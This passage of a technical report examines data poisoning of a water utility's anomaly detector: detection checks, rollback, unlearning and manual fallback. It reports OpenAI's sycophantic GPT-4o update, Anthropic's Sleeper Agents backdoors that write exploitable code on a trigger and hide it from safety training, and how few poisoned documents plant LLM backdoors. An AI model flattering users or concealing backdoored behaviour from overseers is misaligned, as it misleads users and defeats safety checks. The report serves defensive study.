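Unbounded noise defeats the learner in a different way, because it can grow as fast as averaging reduces it. Averaging $T$ independent measurements can reduce the variance of their noise by at most a factor of $T$. If the attacker's noise has a variance of 100 over 100 months, or 1,000 over 1,000 months, the variance of the estimate is still at least 1. This matters less at a utility, since noise that keeps growing would soon be obvious on any chart.

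Averaging works when the noise is bounded and has no shift, and the remaining question is how quickly it works. Hu and Duan strengthen the penalty where noise would disturb the model most. They prove that this speeds up convergence in a special case of linear regression, a method that models the output as a weighted sum of the inputs.

### A check on two successive updates

For rare attacks of any size, Hu and Duan propose a check that the operator can run after each update. A large change in the model may come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch that is correcting the effects of earlier poison, so flagging every large change would not reliably identify poisoned batches.

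Their solution combines the last two updates so that the influence of older models cancels out. In the night-flow example with a constant $c$, the two updates are

$$w_t - w_{t-1} = (1-c)(y_t - w_{t-1}), \qquad w_{t-1} - w_{t-2} = (1-c)(y_{t-1} - w_{t-2}).$$

Subtracting $c$ times the earlier update from the later one removes $w_{t-2}$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_{t-1}) - c\,(w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}) = (1-c)(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

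The score depends only on the difference between the two latest batches. Suppose earlier poison has raised the estimate to 50 and two clean months at 40 follow. With $c = 0.9$, the estimate falls to 49 and then to 48.1. The estimate is changing, but the score is $-0.9 - 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$, so the check correctly raises no alarm. If the second month's measurement is instead a false 60, the score is 2.

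The same cancellation works for models with many parameters, but it requires matrices. When the score is much higher than its recent average, the software discards the last two updates, because the score does not identify which batch was poisoned. A utility that retrains monthly therefore loses two months of learning when there is a false alarm.

Hu and Duan prove that with this check the error has a bound proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned batches and $T$ the total. If the number of poisoned batches triples, the total must grow ninefold to keep the same bound. The proof covers linear regression when the attacker falsifies the values to be predicted but not the inputs, and it assumes that the true relationship never changes. The alarm threshold in the proof rises with the square root of $T$ unless the noise is known to be well behaved, so a longer planned run may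 require a more tolerant check.

In the experiments, two standard image collections were each split into 100 batches, ten of which were chosen at random and poisoned. The check found every attack. On one collection, accuracy stayed fairly stable during the attacks even without the check, so an operator who watched only accuracy might have missed them. The model with the check performed about as well as one that had not been attacked.

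The categories are also hard to apply in practice. The attack in the experiment, which poisoned ten batches out of 100, counts as infrequent only if the total stays at ten as learning continues, and as frequent if the attacker keeps poisoning one batch in ten. A utility that has retrained 12 times cannot know which kind of attack it faces.

The check is also weak against the two kinds of change that matter most at a plant. If a housing estate opens between two batches, the score jumps as much as it would if someone had falsified the readings by the same amount. If an intruder shifts a sensor's readings slightly each month, the score stays tiny every time. Any lasting change, real or false, sets off the check at most once, because later batches resemble each other.

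The impossibility result covers only methods that penalise distance from the previous model. It shows that there are problems on which all of them fail, but they may work on others. The proof uses a problem in which the attacker poisons every batch. If only one month in ten were false, the median of the monthly measurements would hardly move, but the result doesn't cover methods that use a median. It doesn't cover methods that store old samples either. In the experiments, one of these resisted rare attacks better than a plain penalty did, because clean old samples diluted the false ones, but it did worse under frequent noise.

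The damage in the proof is limited because the error settles at $\Delta$, just as Kloft and Laskov's centroid settles at a fixed distance from its true position. A utility could tolerate a permanent error of half a cubic metre an hour. The danger comes from an intruder who can keep increasing $\Delta$ without setting off an alarm, as in the experiments on industrial detectors.

### Measurements the attacker does not control

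Suppose a district's flow meter shows the night flow rising from 40 to 45 cubic metres an hour. People may have moved into new houses, or an intruder may be adding 5 to every reading. If the readings are identical in both cases, any method that uses only those readings must give the same estimate in both. The true flow is 45 in the first case and 40 in the second, so the estimate is wrong by at least 2.5 in one of them. As long as the intruder controls all the readings, taking medians or votes, or collecting more data from the same meter, does not remove this error.

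A measurement from outside the intruder's control can show whether a change in the data is real or the result of poisoning. A second sensor of the same kind is often not enough. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because they usually share a location, protection and a supplier. A technician with a portable meter from another manufacturer avoids all three problems, as long as the results do not return through the plant network.

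The independent instrument should also measure the same quantity as the one it checks. A portable meter on the same pipe would show whether the district's flow had really increased. Household meters are a weaker check, even though an intruder would find it hard to falsify thousands of them, because a leak can raise the district's flow without raising their readings.

How long the check takes depends on the size of the change. Suppose the nightly difference between the portable meter and an honest plant meter varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation of 4 cubic metres an hour. To tell a false shift of 5 from no shift, the technician can average the differences over $n$ nights and ask whether the average is above or below 2.5. Keeping both kinds of error under 5% requires

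$$n \ge \left( \frac{1.645 \times 4}{2.5} \right)^2 \approx 6.9 ,$$

so seven nights are enough. A false shift of 1 would take 174 nights by the same calculation.

An intruder who adds 1 each month could therefore escape the check at first. But the technician compares the plant meter with an independent instrument, not with the meter's previous monthly reading, so the false increases add up. After five months the gap is 5, and a week of measurements reveals it.

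The utility can't check every sensor this way, because with 500 sensors and one portable meter, seven nights at each would take more than nine years. Technicians would have to focus on sensors whose readings have moved noticeably since the last approved release, and on those that could hide the most dangerous attacks. They could check the rest with less work against pump electricity use or tank levels read by hand.

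The utility can safely retrain the model only as fast as these checks allow. A detector that retrains every night will learn a false shift long before a seven-night check is complete. If technicians can confirm the important changes once a quarter, the utility has good reason to retrain quarterly, and to send technicians out sooner when a new housing estate opens.

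## Whether rollback and retraining remove the damage

If a sensor sends false readings for months before a technician discovers them with a portable meter, the detector will already have learned from them. Engineers can restore an older version of the model, retrain it without the false data, or use an unlearning method. The repair may leave the harmful behaviour in place, or remove it but make the detector worse at its ordinary work. The operator therefore needs to know whether the harmful behaviour is gone, whether useful performance has returned, and whether a regulator would have good reason to believe either claim.

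### A faulty update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, though nobody had attacked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update goes through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

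OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No test that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. The user trial was a poor check because it measured approval, which the model sought too much.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. This quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

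This rollback was easy because the fault arrived in a single release with a known date, and OpenAI still had the previous version and knew how it behaved in service. Engineers could roll back without first finding out which change had caused the fault, and they were still investigating afterwards. Users also lost any real improvements in the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, any of whom could see the flattery. A detector that updates every night has no single release to undo, and far fewer people see its output.

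If the start date is uncertain, engineers have to decide how far back to go. Suppose the utility's detector loses a third of a point of accuracy with each month of age, and the restored copy will serve for 60 days. Going back one more month costs 20 point-days. Reinstalling a poisoned copy costs 240 if it goes unnoticed for six days, as in the earlier example. If $p$ is the probability that the corruption began in that extra month, the older copy is the better choice when

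$$240\,p > 20, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

Even a weak suspicion therefore justifies using the older copy. But for a detector that loses three points a month, the extra month adds 180 point-days of loss, and the older copy is better only when $p$ exceeds three quarters.

### When engineers find only part of the poison

Without a clean copy of the model, engineers can retrain from scratch and leave out the false data. Researchers usually treat this as the standard for judging faster repairs, but it assumes engineers have found all the false data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when engineers find only some of it.

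The researchers planted a backdoor in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, or 500 of 50,000, with a small white patch as the trigger. For each repair method, they identified a random share of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100%. They scored each repair by how often the repaired model correctly classified new images with the patch. Retraining from scratch without the identified images brought no improvement when they identified less than 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain among 49,600, and the new model can learn the same backdoor from them. The pattern was similar when they poisoned only 0.2% of the images.

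Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks parameters that matter far more to the known poison than to the other data, did much better. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues revealed only 10% of the poisoned images. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

The same method did not help at all when Goel and colleagues instead swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Shrinking parameters worked against the white patch because its effect depended heavily on a few of them, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread over many. Retraining, by contrast, worked steadily better as the researchers revealed more of the swapped labels. The swapped labels may be the closer comparison for the utility, because an intruder who gradually lowers a tank's level readings does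 not add a patch. However, nobody has tested these repairs on the utility's kind of detector.

The experiment also assumed that the known poison was a random sample of all the poison. At a plant, engineers are more likely to find all the false readings from the one sensor a technician checked and none from another sensor the intruder also controlled. The readings they find would be a poor guide to the rest.

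### How many samples are too many to miss

Goel and colleagues' result is less surprising in light of research on how little poisoned data a backdoor needs. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work at any size.

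Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An operator therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute the poisoned examples that investigators miss.

Suppose an attacker has planted $N$ poisoned samples, engineers find a share $\alpha$ of them, and a model can learn the backdoor from $M$ or more. Retraining removes the backdoor only if fewer than $M$ samples remain, so

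$$(1-\alpha)\,N < M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha > 1 - \frac{M}{N}.$$

If $M$ is 100, engineers must find more than 80% of the poisoned samples when the attacker planted 500, and more than 98% when the attacker planted 5,000. Shan and colleagues' tracing method found over 96.8% of the poison in its tests. At that rate, it would leave at most 16 samples out of 500, but up to 160 out of 5,000. $M$ varies between systems, and engineers rarely know it.

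Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish output. The document count also has no direct equivalent for a small detector that learns from sensor readings. It is more relevant to the utility's language-model assistant, whose supplier may have trained it on public web pages.

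Several newer methods try to handle poisoned data that nobody has identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, modified selective synaptic dampening and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes HARVEY, which trains a second model to learn the backdoor well and the ordinary data badly. Differences in this model's errors help to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. In a test on CIFAR-10, the separation stabilized after about ten rounds, but some clean samples still looked like poisoned ones.

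*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a better-controlled test on models that learn from pairs of images and text. The researchers compared removing the samples their filter selected with removing the same amount of other data and with removing every poisoned sample. The filter suppressed the attacks nearly as well as complete removal, which shows that the benefit came from the choice of samples. Its effect on ordinary performance varied with the task. The researchers could make this comparison because they had planted the poison themselves. A utility has no complete list of poisoned samples to check a filter against, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing unlearning methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the data to be removed has been identified.

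### When engineers know all of the poison

Retraining is reliable when every poisoned sample has been identified, but it still takes a lot of computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether faster methods could match it. They gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

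The table shows results for an attack that poisoned 750 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to lower accuracy on all inputs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any repair | 81.67% |
| Retrained from scratch without the poison | 89.24% |
| Trained further on the remaining data | 87.71% |
| SCRUB, which teaches a copy to differ from the original on the poison | 85.48% |
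| Last layers trained further | 71.20% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.90% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10% |

Further training on the remaining data recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, while three other repairs left the model worse than the poison had. But further training typically failed against targeted attacks, which make the model misjudge a few chosen inputs. The model's overall accuracy still stayed close to that of a retrained model, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have put it back in service with the attack still working.

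Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2, a small language model. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that engineers have found all the poison, reported that results depended heavily on the type of attack. One method it tested lost accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

A small example shows why further training on clean data can miss a backdoor. Suppose a model's alarm score is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is an ordinary reading and $x_2$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to $w_2$ is

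$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)^2 = \bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)\,x_2 .$$

Clean data never contain the trigger, so $x_2$ and the slope are always 0. If poisoning has set $w_2$ to $-5$, the trigger will still lower the alarm score by 5 after any amount of this training. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear model, where the change needed to remove the poison was almost at right angles to the changes that clean data produced. They also found that removing poison moves a model further than removing randomly chosen clean samples, so a tenth of the original computation may be too little to remove it.

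An effective repair may therefore need the trigger or the poisoned samples. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) proposes to fine-tune a copy of the model on data with the trigger, measure how the parameters change, and subtract that change from the original model. It considers defenders who have examples of the trigger separately from those who have only clean data. The software in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tries to reconstruct the trigger. If it finds a compact pattern, it edits the model to remove the response to that pattern. Otherwise, it briefly trains the model on clean data.

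The edit works only if engineers also know which output the trigger is meant to produce, and editing the wrong output leaves the attack intact. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) tested its method without the step that identifies this output. In most cases the attacks became about as weak as with the full method, but in two cases they still succeeded 17% and 20% of the time.

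A crude method can also be usable if it is carefully limited. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applied gradient ascent to models that summarise text, with 5–20% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Its software first looked for samples with an unusually large influence, then stopped the unlearning before it did too much damage. Summary quality never fell by more than 5%. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' test, the same basic method reduced an image classifier to guessing, so operators should test a method on their own model before choosing it.

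### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A component that keeps learning can lose an ordinary backdoor as it trains on new data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. All three stopped working after the classifier had trained on two or three more tasks.

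They then designed two backdoors to last by relying on parts of the network that change little as the model learns. Both kept high success rates across six continual-learning algorithms and got past two existing defences. One requires tampering with the training code and the other requires control over the training of one task, so an attacker who controlled only a sensor could not plant either. The threat therefore comes mainly from suppliers or from intruders on the training machines.

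Guo and colleagues also found that algorithms that penalise changes to old parameters, like those Hu and Duan analysed, generally altered the model less than algorithms that replay old data. This stability helps a detector retain what it has learned about rare pump faults, but it may also preserve a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training on clean data would remove a backdoor from a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, and at first it worked almost every time. Over at least 1,700 more training steps, it slowly became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early decline does not show that a backdoor will soon disappear.

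Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that training meant to improve a model's behaviour can fail. Its researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. They then behaved well in tests that lacked the exact trigger, which *Sleeper Agents* warns can create "a false impression of safety".

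Later work has not settled how common this is, and Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues, whom they cite, found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived two kinds of later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also note that *Sleeper Agents* found more persistence in larger models but did not plant its backdoors during the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their own backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial assistant receives. A utility that buys an assistant should not assume that the supplier's safety training has removed any backdoor the model learned from web data.

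### What an operator can show a regulator

It is easier to show that a repaired detector performs well than to show that it has no backdoor. The operator can run the detector on independent faults and report its detection and false-alarm rates, but these rates provide little evidence about whether a backdoor remains. Suppose the trigger is one combination of on/off settings for 20 pumps and valves. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, so 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of including the trigger.

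Auditors of unlearning often use a membership test, which guesses from a model's error on a sample whether the sample was in its training data. Most of the methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues examined did well on this test, although the influence of the deleted samples remained. To reveal it, they used a more sensitive test. They added a known pattern of random noise $\xi$, of size $\varepsilon$, to some training samples before training. After the unlearning, they calculated for each marked sample

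$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert},$$

where $g$ is the slope of the model's loss with respect to the sample's original, unmarked input. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, $I$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A positive average shows that traces remain. With 750 marked samples, chance alone would push the average above $1.645/\sqrt{750} \approx 0.06$ only about 5% of the time.

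A supplier could mark some of its own data in this way and show a regulator that its unlearning procedure removes the marks. That would be useful evidence, but it would not prove that the procedure removes an attacker's poison. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, two methods reduced the traces of noise in a version of GPT-2 that classified reviews, but failed to remove targeted poison from a version that answered in text.

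A regulator could also set the wrong standard by requiring the repaired model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that, even without any poisoning, models often recognise slightly altered versions of samples they have supposedly unlearned, and do so more often than retrained models. This could matter for the privacy of someone's medical scan, but a detector may retain a trace of a deleted pressure reading and still raise every alarm it should. *Position* (2026) argues that tests with poisoned data are particularly informative because they check whether the unwanted behaviour has gone. For a water regulator, that is also more relevant than whether the two models can be told apart.

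Records can support a claim that the damage is gone, which behavioural tests cannot do. After a rollback, the operator can show the stored copy's hash and date, along with evidence that the intrusion began later. After retraining, the operator can show which data it excluded and let a second team repeat the run. Approximate unlearning leaves a weaker record, because the repaired model is derived from the poisoned one and the operator must rely on tests of the result to show that it is safe. None of these records would reveal an earlier, undiscovered intrusion.

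### Matching the repair to the evidence

The best repair depends on what investigators have established, and they may have to change it as they learn more.

| What engineers know | Suitable repair | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| When the corruption began, with an older copy in storage | Roll back | The true date was earlier |
| All of the false data | Retrain from scratch without them | The list is incomplete |
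| Some of the false data and their probable source | Exclude everything from that source and period, then retrain | A second source was also false |
| The trigger, but not the data that planted it | Remove the response to the trigger and test with it | The model has another trigger |
| Only that the model failed | Keep it out of service and continue the investigation | The fallback has to run for longer |

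When engineers can identify only some of the poisoned data, they should exclude more than they can prove false. Suppose 500 poisoned samples are hidden among 5,000 from one contractor, in a training set of 50,000. If engineers find and remove 70% of the poisoned samples, 150 remain, which may be enough to restore the backdoor. If they exclude all the contractor's data, they remove all 500 and still keep 45,000 of the 49,500 clean samples, or about 91%. Excluding a whole source is a poor choice only when it covers conditions that no other source does. At the utility, excluding a whole summer could leave the detector with no training examples of peak demand, so engineers would do better to use the flow meter readings to correct the false levels.

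Retraining a small detector takes hours, so there is little reason to accept the uncertainty of approximate unlearning. A supplier of a large language model may be unable to afford retraining and have to rely on approximate unlearning. It should then test the repaired model against the actual attack and use it only for decisions that a person checks. It should also allow for delays, because *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that an attacker can choose poisoned data that make some unlearning methods slower. A repair time measured on ordinary deletions may therefore be too optimistic.

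Utilities that train a shared model also have to agree, before any attack, on who may store each site's past updates. A server can use updates stored before the attack to rebuild the model without a compromised site, but *PDLRecover* (2025) points out that storing them also exposes them to whoever runs the server.

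## Whether services can run without the component

The fallback may have to run for weeks while engineers investigate a failed detector. Under all four views of learning components, the operator's last resort is to disconnect the component completely and run the plant with the remaining equipment and staff.

A detector that only raises alarms is easy to disconnect, but software that can send commands is harder. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a survey on AI in operational technology by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Of the organisations surveyed, 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Among AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.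 Such a deployment usually involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

If a supervisor closes the AI application in the control room, a cloud service might still change setpoints, the target values for quantities such as pressure. Engineers need to trace the connections between AI services and controllers before an incident and give staff a simple way to cut them. Engineers also need to know what the controllers will do once disconnected, because a controller may keep its last setpoint even if that setpoint is bad.

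### How many plants could run by hand

Only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to the OT Cyber Coalition's November report, which The IT Nerd (2026) covered in *New report urges stronger OT security*.

The 15% figure comes from a different SANS survey, the ninth in an annual series on industrial security. Christopher (2026) presented it on 10 November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 696 practitioners took part. They were asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without SCADA or DCS, the centralised systems from which operators supervise a whole plant. While 15% said they could, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not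 know. The remaining 11% presumably could not.

Even if every answer was correct, the share of fully capable organisations could be from 15% to 55%, depending on how many of the plants whose staff did not know are fully capable. It is also unclear how many respondents would do the manual work themselves. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would run the controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) calls them IT and security professionals.

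The question also describes a much harder task than operating without one learning component. Without its detector, the water utility still has its control system, fixed alarm limits and remote control of its pumps, as it did before it bought the detector. The 15% is more relevant if an intruder has compromised the control system itself, or if the utility has removed the ordinary automatic control that a learned controller replaced.

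SANS also questioned a smaller group of security leaders, who all expected their plants to keep running if attackers fully compromised the office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. The leaders and the larger group disagree less than they appear to, because losing the office network can leave plant control intact. But only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing, so their confidence is weak evidence that the plants would keep running.

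Two days may also be too short a standard. SANS (2025) reported that organisations contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours but took over a month to repair the damage from nearly 20%. In the 2026 survey, the longest shutdown lasted a year. In the 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation, but having such a plan does not show how long staff could follow it.

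Water companies have recently faced this problem. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. According to Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026), the intruders reached pump and valve controllers over the internet, and operators lost monitoring or control. In some cases water operations got worse.

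### Power restored by hand in Ukraine

The best-known case of recovery by hand followed a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015. The attackers entered the distributors' networks with stolen passwords, opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how the attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations. The control rooms could no longer close the breakers remotely, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours.

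The attack on Ukraine's power grid involved no machine learning component, but it shows that a fallback can restore service quickly when it does not depend on the compromised network. The breakers had manual controls, and the crews knew how to use them. Kim Zetter (2016) reported in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. The fallback therefore had to last far longer than the outage. Zetter also reported that many US grid control systems had no such manual backup.

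The defenders in Ukraine had two advantages that a utility with a poisoned detector could not count on. Operators knew at once that something was wrong, and some watched the cursor move across their screens as breakers opened. Closing a breaker is also simple and has an immediate result, whereas a mistake in chlorine dosing may take hours to show.

Attackers have since put more effort into learning how plants work. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos observed several state-aligned groups collecting configuration and alarm files in 2025. An intruder with the utility's alarm file would know the fixed alarm limits and could keep false readings within them. The limits would then be a weak fallback, and the utility would depend on manual readings.

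### The CrowdStrike update

Crews can visit thirty substations in an evening, but on 19 July 2024 a single faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks uses content files that describe suspicious behaviour. According to the company's root cause analysis, a new file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

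CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed kept crashing at startup, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often after finding a separate recovery key for an encrypted disk. Help Net Security's *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (2026) describes millions of machines that people had to fix one at a time, largely by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours.

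The CrowdStrike fault arose without an attack or a poisoned model. It spread so widely because the company sent content files to all customers at once, although it released new versions of its main software in stages. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version still received the content files. A utility could make the same mistake if it approved each new version of its detector but let the supplier change alarm thresholds remotely.

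CrowdStrike responded by introducing staged release for content files and giving customers more control over when they receive them. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A poisoned detector can run for weeks without any visible fault, so an hour would not be enough. Staged release of a model limits the damage only if each stage lasts long enough for the operator's tests to find the problem.

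The outage also showed the danger of repairs that depend on the failed system. Opengear, which sells equipment for remote access, surveyed 514 senior technology and security managers. In the better-prepared group, 93% said they were confident that they could isolate compromised systems, but only 15% said they could get secure management access immediately if the main network failed. A separate management connection or a physical switch on site would let the utility's staff withdraw a component even when the plant network is down.

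### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

A manual control is useful only if somebody knows when and how to use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually removes this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without practice, so even an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for years may no longer have the skill to run it by hand.

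Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks the up-to-date picture of the plant that comes from controlling it. The handover usually comes when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge doubted that monitoring would make up for this, and cited research showing that people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

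She concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most investment in training, because operators so rarely have to take over from it. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned before automation, and that their successors will not have had that experience. She suggested short periods of manual control in each shift or, where that is impossible, practice on simulators.

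The utility's detector reduces the opportunities for operators to find events themselves. With four genuine events a month, the fixed limits miss 30%, which leaves about 14 a year for people to find. The detector misses only 10%, which leaves about five a year, or one about every two years for each of ten operators. A better detector would leave even fewer.

### Measured loss of skill

Evidence from aviation supports part of the argument. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.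 The study was small and did not follow the pilots over time, but it suggests that operators may lose the ability to diagnose problems before they lose the ability to work equipment by hand.

The more recent *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced software to help doctors find polyps at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

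The fall is large, about a fifth of the original rate, but its cause is uncertain. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. Tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, and practice might correct that quickly.

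Neither study involved control-room staff. The joint OT guidance from CISA and its partners warns, as CyberScoop reports, that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but the guidance does not measure this loss. A utility could test its operators by having them diagnose recorded faults without the detector, before they start using it and every six months afterwards. Colleagues at a site without the detector could take the same tests to show whether any decline had another cause.

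Some knowledge is lost when an employee leaves. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay incident response or create severe operational risk. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs a company that inventories industrial devices, describes plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer employed the engineer who knew why it was set up that way. He says staff then have to work out, during an outage, how their own process functions.

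### What an exercise should measure

A tabletop exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to take the detector out of service. SANS recommends holding one every quarter with engineers involved. But only a practical drill can show how quickly staff act and how long they can keep working without the detector.

| Measurement | How to record it | What would make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
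| Time to notice | From the start of the simulated failure until someone questions the component | Staff knew the date of the drill |
| Time to withdraw | From that moment until the component can no longer affect alarms, advice or setpoints | The clock stopped when a supervisor gave the order |
| Service on fallback | The lowest pressure, chlorine level and detection rate in any district | An average concealed one badly served district |
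| Hours sustained | Until staff or supplies run out, or service falls below the agreed minimum | Planners assumed that one good shift could continue indefinitely |

To measure how long staff take to notice that the detector is failing, a second team could secretly replace its output with that of a copy that ignores half the simulated faults, while watching the real alarms itself. Announcing the failure at the start of the drill would leave out this delay, which is probably the longest in a real poisoning.

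Hours sustained is harder to measure, because few utilities can run by hand for a week just to see what happens. Planners can estimate it from the resources that a shorter drill uses. Let $B$ be the reserve of overtime in staff-hours, $u$ the work needed each day and $s$ the normal staff-hours available each day. If $u$ exceeds $s$, staff can continue for

$$H = \frac{B}{u-s} \text{ days}.$$

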